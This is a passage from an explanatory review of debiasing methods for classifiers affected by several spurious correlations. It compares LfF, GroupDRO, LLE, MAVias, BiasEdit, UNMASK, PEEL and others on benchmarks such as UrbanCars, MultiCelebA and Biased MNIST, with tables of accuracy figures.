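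Standard training relied more on the left colour than the right, so LfF's first, biased network probably did too. LfF would then have given high weights to images with an unusual left colour. If the two colours are independent within each class, the right colour still matched the digit in most of those images, so the second network could fit them without learning the digit's shape. LfF worked as designed on the bias that its first network had learned, but when neither colour matched the digit, it was right 5.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, 20.8% for standard training without debiasing and 52.3% for GroupDRO.

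The other three implicit methods also did worse than standard training on these images. EIIL and PGI made the network more dependent on the left colour, which it already relied on most. Kim and colleagues took the figures for all four implicit methods from the paper that introduced DebiAN, so differences between the two sets of experiments may explain DebiAN's five-point deficit, but LfF's pattern is much too large to be explained this way.

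### MultiCelebA: the shortfall depends on the method

On the portraits in MultiCelebA, with gender and age as the biases, LfF did nearly as well as GroupDRO. Kim and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, three times each. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Neither conflicts | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
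| Standard training | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 63.8 |
| LfF | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 75.8 |
| JTT | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| DebiAN | 64.4 | 63.6 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 55.8 |
| GroupDRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 78.4 |

LfF again corrected only one of the two biases. An unusual gender no longer lowered its accuracy, but an unusual age still lowered it by about eight points, compared with nine under standard training. The remaining age bias did much less damage than the remaining colour bias in Multi-Color MNIST, because the network had never relied much on age. Correcting the dominant bias can therefore be enough if the intended feature outweighs the other bias, which is also the condition for partial annotation to work. In-distribution accuracy fell from 97.0% to 81.9% with LfF, and almost as far, to 83.5%, with GroupDRO.

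JTT and DebiAN appear to do much better than standard training when both biases conflict with the label, but random guessing would score 50%. JTT lost accuracy whenever either bias conflicted with the label, so it had removed neither. Kim and colleagues suggest that removing one correlation interfered with removing the other.

DebiAN reportedly reduced the bias from age but not the bias from gender. This conclusion is uncertain because the results varied widely across its three runs. On images where neither bias conflicted, the standard deviation was 30 points, so the average does not describe a typical run.

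### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also measured three known biases in ImageNet, using altered test images:

- **Watermark.** They placed a transparent watermark in Chinese characters over every validation image. The watermark gap is the resulting change in accuracy. The carton gain is the rise in accuracy on cartons alone, many of which carry such a watermark in the training set.
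- **Texture.** The texture gap is the change in accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have artificial textures.
- **Background.** The background gap is the change in accuracy when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own.

All methods retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Accuracies are in per cent and the other columns in percentage points.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Background gap |
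|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| LfF | 76.35 | −26.19 | +36 | −69.34 | −5.61 |
| JTT | 76.33 | −26.40 | +32 | −69.48 | −5.55 |
| DebiAN | 76.33 | −26.40 | +36 | −69.37 | −5.53 |
| EIIL | 71.55 | −33.48 | +24 | −66.04 | −6.42 |

Li and colleagues conclude that every one of these methods amplified at least one shortcut, but it would be more accurate to say that LfF, JTT and DebiAN had almost no effect. For these three, the watermark gap grew by at most one point and the background gap by less than half a point. The carton gain rose by six points for LfF and DebiAN, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that is a difference of three images.

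EIIL's effect was mostly harmful. Its ordinary accuracy fell by nearly five points, and its watermark gap grew by eight. Its texture gap shrank only because ordinary accuracy fell more than accuracy on the stylised images, which dropped from 7.0% to 5.5%.

The frozen features only partly explain these poor results. When Li and colleagues retrained the same last layer on images with added watermarks, the watermark gap shrank to 5.8 points, so the features allowed a large improvement that the implicit methods didn't achieve.

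### Newer methods on CelebA in 2026

A comparison from May 2026 includes several more recent methods. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, rebuilt CelebA so that smiling people were mostly young and female and the others mostly older and male. The task was to recognise smiling, and no method had bias annotations. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Approach | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
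|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 96.62 | 46.90 |
| LfF | Weights images by a biased network's errors | 62.15 | 51.08 |
| LfF + BE | LfF with a more strongly biased first network | 38.17 | 34.83 |
| SoftCon | Contrastive learning | 96.89 | 51.75 |
| DeNetDM | Varies the depth of the network | 96.17 | 47.58 |
| DFA | Swaps features between images | 79.56 | 53.75 |
| SelecMix | Blends pairs of images | 79.81 | 50.41 |
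| BiasAdv | Alters images with adversarial attacks | 95.58 | 46.25 |

None of these methods raised worst-group accuracy by more than seven points, and none got far above the 50% expected from guessing. LfF gained only four points on the worst group and lost 34 points of in-distribution accuracy, a very poor exchange for most uses. SoftCon gained slightly more on the worst group at no cost in ordinary accuracy. (Seo and colleagues' own method, which edits the training images, did better than all of these.)

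The result for LfF + BE looks like overcorrection. Most in-distribution images are aligned with both biases, so a network with 38% accuracy must have misclassified many of these easy images. It may have learned to treat a class's usual gender and age as evidence against that class. If so, its worst group might even be an aligned one.

### Partition-and-Debias: looking for biases at several depths

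The methods described so far divide the data only once, into aligned and conflicting examples. Partition-and-Debias (PnD) detects several biases at once, in different layers of the network. Li, Vo and Nakayama based it on an experiment with Biased MNIST. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise the digits, froze it, and tested how well a simple classifier could predict each of the eight attributes from the output of each of the network's four blocks. Background texture was easiest to predict after the first block, position and size after the last, and most of the others after the third.

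PnD uses this pattern as follows:

1. Train two encoders side by side, one for the biases and one for the intended feature, each with four blocks.
2. After each block, add an "expert" made up of a bias classifier and a debiased classifier, which learn in much the same way as LfF's two networks.
3. Penalise neighbouring experts when their bias classifiers make similar predictions, so that each is more likely to learn a different bias.
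4. Later in training, swap features between images. A prediction should stay the same when only the bias features change, and should change when the intended features do.
5. Combine the four experts' predictions, using weights that the network also learns.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. All biases agree with the class 95% of the time. The task in Modified IMDB is to classify faces as young or old, and the biases are gender and glasses. OccamNet is an earlier method that favours simple features.

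| Method | Biased MNIST, seven biases | Modified IMDB, two biases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.9 | 74.3 |
| LfF | 35.2 | 63.2 |
| DebiAN | 46.5 | 72.4 |
| OccamNet | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| PnD | 70.4 | 74.3 |

On the seven-bias data, PnD scored more than 16 points above standard training, while LfF scored almost 19 points below it. LfF had beaten standard training in the 2021 test, where the correlations were weaker. PnD also did best in tests with one to six biases. On the face data, PnD did no better than standard training, and it scored half a point lower when the researchers strengthened the correlations to 99%.

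On the original CelebA, where the task was to recognise lipstick, average worst-group accuracy across four biases rose only from 57.4% to 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy was still only 32.7% for gender and 27.9% for heavy make-up, two of the four biases.

Most of PnD's gain on the digits doesn't seem to come from finding biases. A version with classifiers at all four depths, but without the example weights or the other debiasing steps, reached 67.5% accuracy, achieving about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over standard training. With experts only after the last block, accuracy was 52.1%. Li, Vo and Nakayama suggest that using several depths makes the network use more varied parts of the image, so a single feature is less likely to determine the prediction. If so, PnD is more like spectral decoupling than like LfF.

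PnD also needs some bias-conflicting images in the training set. The researchers acknowledge that it performs worse without them and that the extra experts make the network larger.

### Selecting a small training set

Fazla and Hashemi's method, from June 2026, leaves the final training procedure alone and changes the data instead. It selects a small part of the training set in five steps:

1. Train a deliberately biased network. After each epoch, give each image the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so that images the network already finds easy count more.
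2. Freeze this network and train another, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to its class scores. Where the biased network is confident and correct, the new one has little left to learn.
3. Average each network's loss on every image over the whole of training. This gives one score for how hard the image is to classify by the bias and another for how hard it is to classify by the intended feature.
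4. Divide the images into two clusters by the biased network's losses. Select from the high-loss cluster first, then fill the remaining places from the low-loss cluster, using the score for the intended feature.
5. Train a new network in the standard way on the selected images.

In the first step, an image with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss has a weight of 0.007.

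With 10% of the training images and no group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds. On UrbanCars-B, it reached 84.3%, compared with 66.0% for standard training with balanced classes and 71.3% for GroupDRO.

The UrbanCars-B result is not good evidence that the method handles two biases. Fazla and Hashemi's formulation has one hidden bias with two values, and they define worst-group accuracy over the four resulting groups. Standard training also scored 66.0% on UrbanCars-B, far above its 28.4% on UrbanCars images that conflict with both biases. An appendix extends the theory of learning speed to several biases, but the algorithm still sorts the images into only two clusters.

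In the original UrbanCars, selecting 10% of the images could balance the backgrounds but leave the object bias in place. The selection would contain 400 images per class. If the biased network relied only on the background, the high-loss cluster would contain the 200 images with an unusual background, and the other 200 selected images would have a usual one. The object would still agree with the class about 95% of the time, unless the selection happened to favour unusual objects.

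If the biased network instead had a high loss on every image that conflicts with either bias, the cluster would contain 390 images, and only ten aligned images would be added. Background and object would then each be usual in exactly half of the selected images, so neither would predict the class. Which case occurs depends on what the biased network has learned when it assigns the scores. Giving easy images extra weight in the first step could make the less favourable case more likely, because it reinforces whichever bias the network learns first.

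## Can knowing the kind of bias replace annotating every example?

Knowing the kind of bias can often replace annotating every example if developers can change the bias in an image without changing the class. On UrbanCars, methods that swap backgrounds and objects have done better than explicit methods that had both biases annotated in every image. But someone has to name the biases first. When language models do this and image generators make the edits, the gains are usually smaller, and a small share of bad edits can cancel them.

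### One classifier for each kind of alteration

Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) in the same paper as UrbanCars. Developers tell the method which biases to expect and supply one way of altering images for each. It then works as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the training images. In UrbanCars, one kind of copy has a background from the other class, and another kind has an object from the other class.
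2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of image, including the unaltered ones, on top of a shared feature extractor.
3. Train a selector to recognise which alteration an image has undergone. Its gradients do not reach the feature extractor, so they do not encourage the extractor to encode the biases.
4. At test time, combine the class scores of all the last layers, weighted by the selector's output.

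LLE needs class labels but no bias annotations. On UrbanCars it reached 96.7% in-distribution accuracy. Its accuracy was 2.1 points lower on images that conflict with the background bias, 2.7 points lower on those that conflict with the object bias, and 5.9 points lower, at 90.8%, on those that conflict with both. Domain-independent training, the best explicit method in the same study, reached 89.4% on images that conflict with both biases, but its in-distribution accuracy was almost eight points lower than LLE's. Like the other methods in the study, LLE still benefited from annotated validation images.

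For ImageNet, they altered watermarks, textures and backgrounds, and retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The table compares LLE with training on one kind of alteration at a time. Ordinary accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
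| Altered watermarks | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Altered textures | 75.94 | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Altered backgrounds | 76.03 | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |
| LLE | 76.25 | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −3.82 |

Each single alteration mainly corrected its own bias, while LLE reduced all the gaps with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the texture gap remained very large. The separate layers and the selector both helped. The texture gap was 66.8 points when a single final layer was trained on all the altered images, and the watermark gap was 17.8 points when a plain average replaced the selector.

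LLE can't correct a bias that its developers don't know about, such as ImageNet's watermark before 2022.

### MAVias: tags from an image, judged by a language model

In 2025 Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *MAVias*, gave the task of naming biases to outside models:

1. An image-tagging model describes each training image with words from a vocabulary of 4,585. A picture of a sedan might get "car", "road", "hydrant", "tree" and "red".
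2. GPT-4o, a large language model, picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class.
3. OpenCLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, converts those tags into a list of numbers.
4. During training, a small extra layer turns these numbers into class scores z_tag, and the method adds them to the main network's own scores: z = z_main + z_tag.

As in *BAdd*, an earlier paper by the same group, the main network gains little from learning the biases because the tag branch's added scores already reflect them. MAVias drops the tag branch after training. For urban cars in the UrbanCars training set, the tag branch was right on 98.4% of images with the usual background and object. It was wrong on all ten images where both were unusual, so the main network had to learn from those.

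MAVias tries to suppress every irrelevant tag, without testing whether a network would have relied on it. On UrbanCars this left gaps of 4.1 points for the background, 2.4 for the object and 6.7 for both. These gaps are nearly as small as LLE's, and MAVias achieved them without anyone listing the two biases.

The advantage was less clear on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and no annotated biases. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced each background with one from a random class, MAVias was 89.6% accurate, compared with 85.1% for standard training and 88.9% for spectral decoupling, which uses no outside model. Spectral decoupling was more accurate on ordinary images (98.2% against 96.9% for MAVias), but MAVias relied less on backgrounds. On images with the object blacked out, which a good classifier should not be able to classify, MAVias was right 21.8% of the time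 and spectral decoupling 31.4%.

On UrbanCars, GPT-4o recognised only 71.7% of the tags that people considered relevant to the class, so it treated more than a quarter of them as possible biases. This seemed to do little harm, perhaps because a few words describe a car much less precisely than the picture does.

### BiasEdit: statistics on keywords, then new images

BiasEdit, the method that Seo and colleagues proposed, checks candidates against the data. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image. For a class c, the method keeps a keyword a if it makes the class more likely, so that P(c | a) > P(c). From these it selects the keyword with the highest mutual information,

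I = H(class) − H(class | keyword),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and "keyword" records whether the keyword is present.

Suppose half of 1,000 portraits show young people, and "woman" describes 475 of the young faces and 25 of the old ones. The keyword reduces the uncertainty about age from 1 bit to 0.29, so its mutual information with age is 0.71 bits. If "snacks" describes one young face and no old ones, it passes the first test perfectly, but its mutual information is 0.001 bits. When Seo and colleagues removed the mutual information step, the method selected "snacks" as the bias for young faces.

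A text-guided image editor then makes two new versions of each training image. One keeps the class and changes the bias, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The other keeps the bias and changes the class, turning the same young woman into an old woman. BiasEdit adds all the new images to the original data and trains in the standard way.

This can help even when the bias agrees with the class in every training image, leaving no conflicting images to reweight. When Seo and colleagues tested it on such data, accuracy on conflicting test images rose from 38.0% to 62.5% for young and old faces, and from 21.7% to 58.3% on Waterbirds. To handle two biases, gender and age, in their version of CelebA, they took the two highest-ranking keywords for each class, such as "female" and "young" for smiling people. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 63.4%, almost ten points above the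 best implicit method they tested, and in-distribution accuracy hardly changed.

The statistics can't be used to distinguish a bias from the intended feature. BiasEdit removes keywords that name the class itself, but if the task were to tell birds from dogs, "beak" would also have high mutual information and could be mistaken for a bias. The method also adds every edited image to the training set without checking it. In a survey, 22 people rated edited web photographs of doctors and nurses an average of 4.1 out of 5 for making the intended change, so most of these edits were probably usable.

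### UNMASK: patterns that a program can check

In August 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, applied a stricter test to text classifiers. The method has four stages:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and writes possible shortcuts as short programs that return true or false. One might check whether a sentence contains "never".
2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep the patterns that reliably accompany a particular label.
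3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier relies on the pattern.
4. The programs label the training examples, and an existing explicit method uses these labels as group annotations.

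The third stage matters because a model may not use a correlation in the data as a shortcut. Of ten patterns found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, relied on six. The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when one of these patterns was present, yet neither model relied on that pattern.

On HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with overlapping words, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. On CivilComments, DFR with machine-made groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with human labels. The patterns covered six of the eight identity groups in the evaluation, but not "male" or "female".

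UNMASK balances each pattern separately, so nine patterns and two classes give 36 groups instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination. This avoids most of the empty groups that cause problems for GroupDRO, but it doesn't balance rare combinations of patterns.

How much UNMASK's discovered patterns helped also depended on the correction method. With DFR, they did 3.7 points better than the best simpler way of finding patterns, but with a bias-only model instead, groups based on single-word statistics did 3.4 points better than UNMASK's.

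### Debiasing from users' own descriptions

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) used a debiasing method without specifying any bias. They predicted whether answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were helpful, and wanted the predictions not to depend on the writer's name, gender, country, reputation or level of activity. Instead of labels for these attributes, they used the short descriptions that users write about themselves.

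Let x be a language model's representation of a question and answer, and h its representation of the writer's profile. The method, H-SAL, computes

Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢhᵢᵀ,

which records how the two vary together across n examples. A singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions in x that vary most strongly with the profiles. If the columns of U are the first k of these directions, H-SAL replaces x with

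x̂ = (I − UUᵀ)x,

which removes them. A new classifier then learns to predict helpfulness from x̂. The main experiments removed 50 directions.

Shao and colleagues measured the gap between groups of users in the share of helpful answers that the classifier recognised. Between countries on Stack Overflow, the gap fell from 11.5 points to 2.0 with profiles and to 3.4 with country labels. Across five attributes and four sites, profiles left a smaller gap than labels in 13 of 20 comparisons, a larger gap in five and the same gap in two. Removing 50 random directions had little effect.

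The comparison somewhat favours the profiles, because the label-based version removed fewer directions. Accuracy was also lower with profiles in all 20 cases, usually by less than two points. Profiles did clearly worse than labels where users' descriptions contained little about the attribute. On the English-language site, the gap between more and less active users fell from 9.6 to 6.5 points with profiles but to 3.6 with labels.

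H-SAL does not test the candidate directions separately. It removes whatever varies with the profiles, which may include information about helpfulness. For example, a user who mentions a degree in linguistics may actually write better answers about grammar.

### PEEL: propose, edit, evaluate, learn

Alavi's method, PEEL, tests possible biases on the trained network itself and repeats the search after each correction. It starts from a network with standard training:

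1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each kind to held-out images. A validator, usually another model, rejects edited images in which the class seems to have changed.
3. Measure how far each kind of edit moves the network's score for one class relative to the other. Compare this with null edits that should not matter, such as mirroring or cropping the image.
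4. Audit 50 accepted edits of every kind that moves the score significantly more than the null edits. Discard the kind if the upper confidence limit on its share of bad edits exceeds 15%.
5. Retrain the network with the remaining edits applied at random to every training image. An extra penalty discourages different predictions for an image and its edited copy.
6. Return to step 2 with the new network, and stop when no remaining kind of edit passes the test.

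If none of the 50 audited edits is bad, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad edits is 5.8%. The audit would still pass with three bad edits, which give a limit of about 14.8%, but it would fail with four.

PEEL measures changes in the score because a test that looks only for changed predictions can miss a bias. When there are several biases, altering one may leave the prediction the same because the others outweigh it. Alavi tested this on a cats-and-dogs dataset with eight added shortcuts. The test based on changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while the score-based test found all eight in every run.

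The test's results also depend on which edits serve as nulls. In one version, Alavi used slight changes in brightness and sharpness. He then tried placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, and the test flagged 10 of 30 as biases. Any large edit tends to move the score when the images come from the network's most and least confident predictions. With placebos as the nulls, the test still detected all the real biases and the false alarms disappeared.

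A variant, MD-PEEL, uses the network's mistakes to propose edits. It compares images that the network misclassifies or barely gets right with those it classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses such as "a seaside setting", leaving out properties of the object itself. MD-PEEL then matches each hypothesis to an edit in a ready-made library or uses an image generator to produce one.

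### Ready-made edits and generated edits

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Waterbirds-2S is the set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Spawrious contains pictures of dogs whose class correlates with the location, with either one or several usual locations per class. Only GroupDRO and DFR had group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds-2S | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one location | Spawrious, several |
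|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| PEEL, edits listed by hand | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, ready-made library | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |

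On all three data sets where ready-made edits exist, both versions used them and beat the methods that had group labels. On UrbanCars, PEEL left gaps of 0.5 points for the background and 2.1 for the object, and none for the two together. As with the cats and dogs, edits can supply combinations that are rare or missing in the training set.

These are very favourable conditions. The researcher had the separate layers of each UrbanCars picture, so the edits were exact, and the library contained only the operations that matter in these benchmarks. Choosing between background, object and watermark swaps is much easier than discovering a bias in ordinary photographs.

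Generated edits improved on standard training in five of six cases, but they beat both GroupDRO and DFR only on the version of Spawrious with several locations. ShortcutProbe, an implicit method in the same comparison, also did better than the edits on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%). Part of its advantage may come from the held-out images it uses for correction, which are balanced in UrbanCars.

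Alavi blames the image editor more than the search for biases. In tests on the two bird data sets and UrbanCars, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the true background category. Some of the rest were meant to change something else, but many failed. The editors succeeded in adding or removing watermarks at most 9% of the time.

On CelebA, PEEL correctly identified "a man" as a feature that affected its predictions of hair colour, but the audit blocked the gender edits, which mattered most. It flagged 11 of 33 as also changing the hair or the person's identity, so PEEL discarded all the gender edits. In one run this left only edits involving beards and sports stadiums, and in the other two it left none.

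Finding the biases may not always be necessary. In a text experiment, Alavi trained on all 12 available kinds of rewriting instead of choosing among them. Accuracy on HANS was 64.7%, compared with 62.8% for MD-PEEL and 59.0% for standard training.

### How bad edits undo the gain

A false accept is an edited image that passes the validator even though its class has changed. For example, the editor may turn a waterbird into a landbird while the training label remains "waterbird". Such images make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the network is more likely to use any bias that the edits don't cover.

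Alavi's linear model gives a limit on how many of these errors training can tolerate. Suppose the intended feature matches the label in a share p of the original images, and a share δ of the training images are false accepts. The feature then matches the label in a share p − δ(2p − 1). The classifier is right on every group, as long as the intended feature points to the right class, only if this share is above σ(R), where R is the sum of the log-odds of the uncovered biases and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). Solving for δ gives the tolerance

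δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

Suppose that p = 1 for Waterbirds-2S and that the edits cover the background but not the watermark, which agrees with the class 90% of the time. Then σ(R) = 0.90 and the tolerance δ* is 0.10. With more than 10% false accepts, the bird would predict the label less reliably than the watermark. If the edits cover both biases, σ(R) = 0.5 and δ* rises to 0.50.

These figures assume classes of equal size. Waterbirds make up 21% of the images, which lowers the tolerances to 0.03 and 0.21. Alavi added this correction after the first predictions proved too optimistic.

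In the experiment, 5% false accepts undid the benefit of covering the background, lowering worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% for standard training. The penalty for inconsistent predictions made the problem worse, because it pushed the network to give the same label to a waterbird and the landbird that replaced it. With 10% false accepts and both biases covered, accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

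Accuracy declined more gradually for cats and dogs with all four shortcuts covered, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30% false accepts.

Real validators can make far more errors than the formula allows. Alavi used a vision-language model to validate edits made by the image editor InstructPix2Pix. The accepted edits had altered the bird or car in 38.5% of cases on Waterbirds-2S, 63.7% on Waterbirds and 81.4% on UrbanCars. Restricting edits to the area outside the object almost eliminated the problem, but this only works when the bias occupies a different part of the picture from the object, so it doesn't work for gender in a portrait.

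The audit is therefore an important part of PEEL. On cats and dogs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.8% to 71.3% by removing edits that replaced the animal but kept the label.

PEEL also calculates an upper bound on the error rate for any mixture of original and validly edited images. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the bound is

error on original images + largest share of predictions changed by an edit / (1 − δ̄),

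where δ̄ is the audit's upper limit on false accepts. It needs fresh images and a fresh audit, and it assumes that the validator doesn't favour some kinds of image over others. On the bird photographs it gave limits of 7.8% to 8.9%, when the measured error was below 2%. The bound doesn't cover images that combine several edits, or biases for which PEEL has no edit.

### Are these methods explicit or implicit?

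The methods get their knowledge of the biases from different places:

| Method | Where the list of biases comes from | Bias information about each training example |
|---|---|---|
| LLE | Developers | None |
| MAVias | Image tags and GPT-4o | Irrelevant tags |
| BiasEdit | Keywords and statistics | Keywords |
| UNMASK | Language model and tests on the classifier | True or false for each pattern |
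| H-SAL | No list | The writer's profile |
| PEEL | Developers, or the network's mistakes | None |

The last step of UNMASK is an explicit method that uses annotations generated by programs. MAVias is similar, although its tags are less precise than group labels. LLE and PEEL use no bias annotations in training, so they would count as implicit under a strict definition, but a developer has to list the backgrounds and watermarks to alter, which clearly requires more knowledge of the biases than JTT or LfF does.

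More importantly, LLE, MAVias and PEEL differ from most implicit methods by relying on a person or an outside model to judge what belongs to the class, which can't be determined from the training data alone. If that judgement is right, it doesn't matter whether the network learns the bias early or late, or whether one bias hides another.

### Biases that the outside model misses or shares

A bias remains uncorrected if no tag, pattern or edit describes it, and correcting only some biases can have side effects on other groups. When Sarridis and colleagues kept only a fifth of the tag vocabulary, MAVias's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 79.4%. UNMASK can't express topic or writing style as a simple true-or-false program. A slight tint from a hospital's scanner might be equally hard to put into words. Sarridis and colleagues also note that cloud-based models are a poor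 choice for sensitive data such as medical images.

Outside models can also mistake the intended feature for a bias. In Alavi's CelebA experiment, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the language model once treated blond hair as part of the context. An edit based on that hypothesis would have changed the class.

Checking one model with another is less reliable if both have learned the same shortcut. CLIP, which several of these methods use, was trained on huge numbers of web images. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in one such collection carry watermarks, as they do in ImageNet. Adding the watermark raised the accuracy of several versions of CLIP on cartons by 12 to 16 points, although none had been trained on ImageNet. If CLIP were used to check whether an edited picture still showed a carton, it might accept a bad edit because the watermark remained, or reject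 a good one because it was gone.

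## Why do the comparisons disagree about which approach is better?

The comparisons disagree mainly because they tested different problems. Shrestha et al. used data with seven biases and annotated one at a time in their main experiment, while Li et al. and Kim et al. used data with two biases and could annotate both. Tuning and the choice of measure can also reverse a ranking on the same data. Researchers have tested some of these differences separately, but mostly on data with a single bias.

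### Three recommendations

In 2021, Shrestha and colleagues argued that the field should focus on implicit methods because explicit methods need additional annotations and did worse on Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, which they considered the more realistic tests.

Li and colleagues recommended using knowledge of the kinds of bias. Naming the kinds takes far less work than labelling every image, so it is feasible for a data set the size of ImageNet. They had also seen explicit methods widen the gap for an unannotated bias, and implicit methods do poorly on UrbanCars. They tried to improve LfF by adding a second biased network so that each could find a different bias, but the joint gap was 71.2 points, slightly worse than the 69.2 for standard training.

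In 2024 Kim and colleagues argued that the problem of handling several biases should first be solved with bias annotations. Research on single biases had moved from supervised to unsupervised methods, and they considered it premature to skip the supervised stage for several biases, a harder problem that few people had studied. They expected that estimated labels could later reduce the cost of annotation.

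These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues make a claim about the order of research. Someone could accept that claim and still prefer an implicit method for a data set without annotations. The disagreement is over the experimental results.

### How the experiments differ

The table compares the main experiment with several biases in each paper.

| | Shrestha and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
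|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Biased MNIST | UrbanCars | MultiCelebA |
| Biases | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Classes | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Images that agree with each bias | 70% | 95% | 95.3% |
| Biases annotated | One at a time, then up to 7 | Both, or one | Both |
| Smallest group with full annotation | Empty | About 10 images | 40 images |
| Network | Four-layer convolutional network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Main measure | Unbiased accuracy | Gaps from in-distribution accuracy | Unbiased accuracy, and accuracy for each combination |
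| Runs | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Tuning | Grid search by unbiased validation accuracy | Mostly published settings, with early stopping by worst-group validation accuracy | Tuned with two biases |

Almost every row differs between the first column and the other two, so we can't tell from the results which difference matters most. UrbanCars and MultiCelebA are much more alike, and on each dataset GroupDRO with annotations for both biases correctly classified about 75% of the images that conflicted with both.

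### How strong was the 2021 result?

How well implicit methods perform depends heavily on the method and the data set. Shrestha and colleagues tested two, LfF and spectral decoupling. On CelebA, spectral decoupling had an unbiased accuracy of 88.6%, level with GroupDRO's 88.5%, but LfF reached only 77.8%, below the 80.3% for standard training. On Biased MNIST, LfF was far ahead of every other method, and spectral decoupling was slightly below standard training.

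On GQA-OOD, LfF scored 45.1% and spectral decoupling 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for standard training. LfF's 0.3-point advantage is too small to be meaningful in a single run. The explicit methods' much lower scores are averages over four ways of defining the groups. With only the two-group division, which matches the test set, IRM reached 47.2% and GroupDRO matched spectral decoupling at 46.9%.

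Averaging also hides a lot of variation on Biased MNIST. The table shows the unbiased accuracy (%) of three explicit methods by which of the seven variables were annotated. Standard training scored 42.0%.

| Annotated variable | RUBi | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 47.9 | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| Digit colour | 24.0 | 19.4 | 22.6 |
| Digit position | 26.6 | 21.4 | 26.8 |
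| Shape of the distractors | 34.5 | 21.5 | 25.2 |
| Colour of the distractors | 49.5 | 40.9 | 28.1 |
| Texture | 43.1 | 29.3 | 24.5 |
| Texture colour | 46.8 | 39.5 | 30.4 |

Shrestha and colleagues write that all the explicit methods did worse than standard training, which is true on average, but RUBi beat standard training with four of the seven variables. Part of the variation may come from tuning, because they chose the settings in a single run with distractor shape annotated and reused them for the other variables. Even so, no explicit method came near LfF's 56.6% with any variable.

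### The number of biases

Kim and colleagues also tested their MultiCelebA networks, trained with gender and age annotated, on a fourth bias, whether the person was smiling. This gives a fairly clean test of what happens when annotations cover a shrinking share of the biases. Accuracy on images that conflicted with every bias in the test was:

| Biases in the test | Standard training (%) | GroupDRO (%) |
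|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0 | 74.6 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 61.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 29.6 |

GroupDRO's advantage in unbiased accuracy fell from 14.6 points when tested on two biases to 3.3 when tested on four. Its training had not changed, so testing for only the annotated biases can make an explicit method look much better than testing for others as well. This probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2021 results, where six of the seven biases had no annotations. But smiling may be an especially hard case, because it raises the cheeks and the task is to recognise high cheekbones.

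The test doesn't show what happens when the number of biases grows and all of them have annotations. Such an experiment may not be possible with photographs. Kim and colleagues had difficulty finding more than four suitable biases even in CelebA, which has 40 attributes, because further attributes were redundant or left some groups in the test set empty.

### The strength of the correlation

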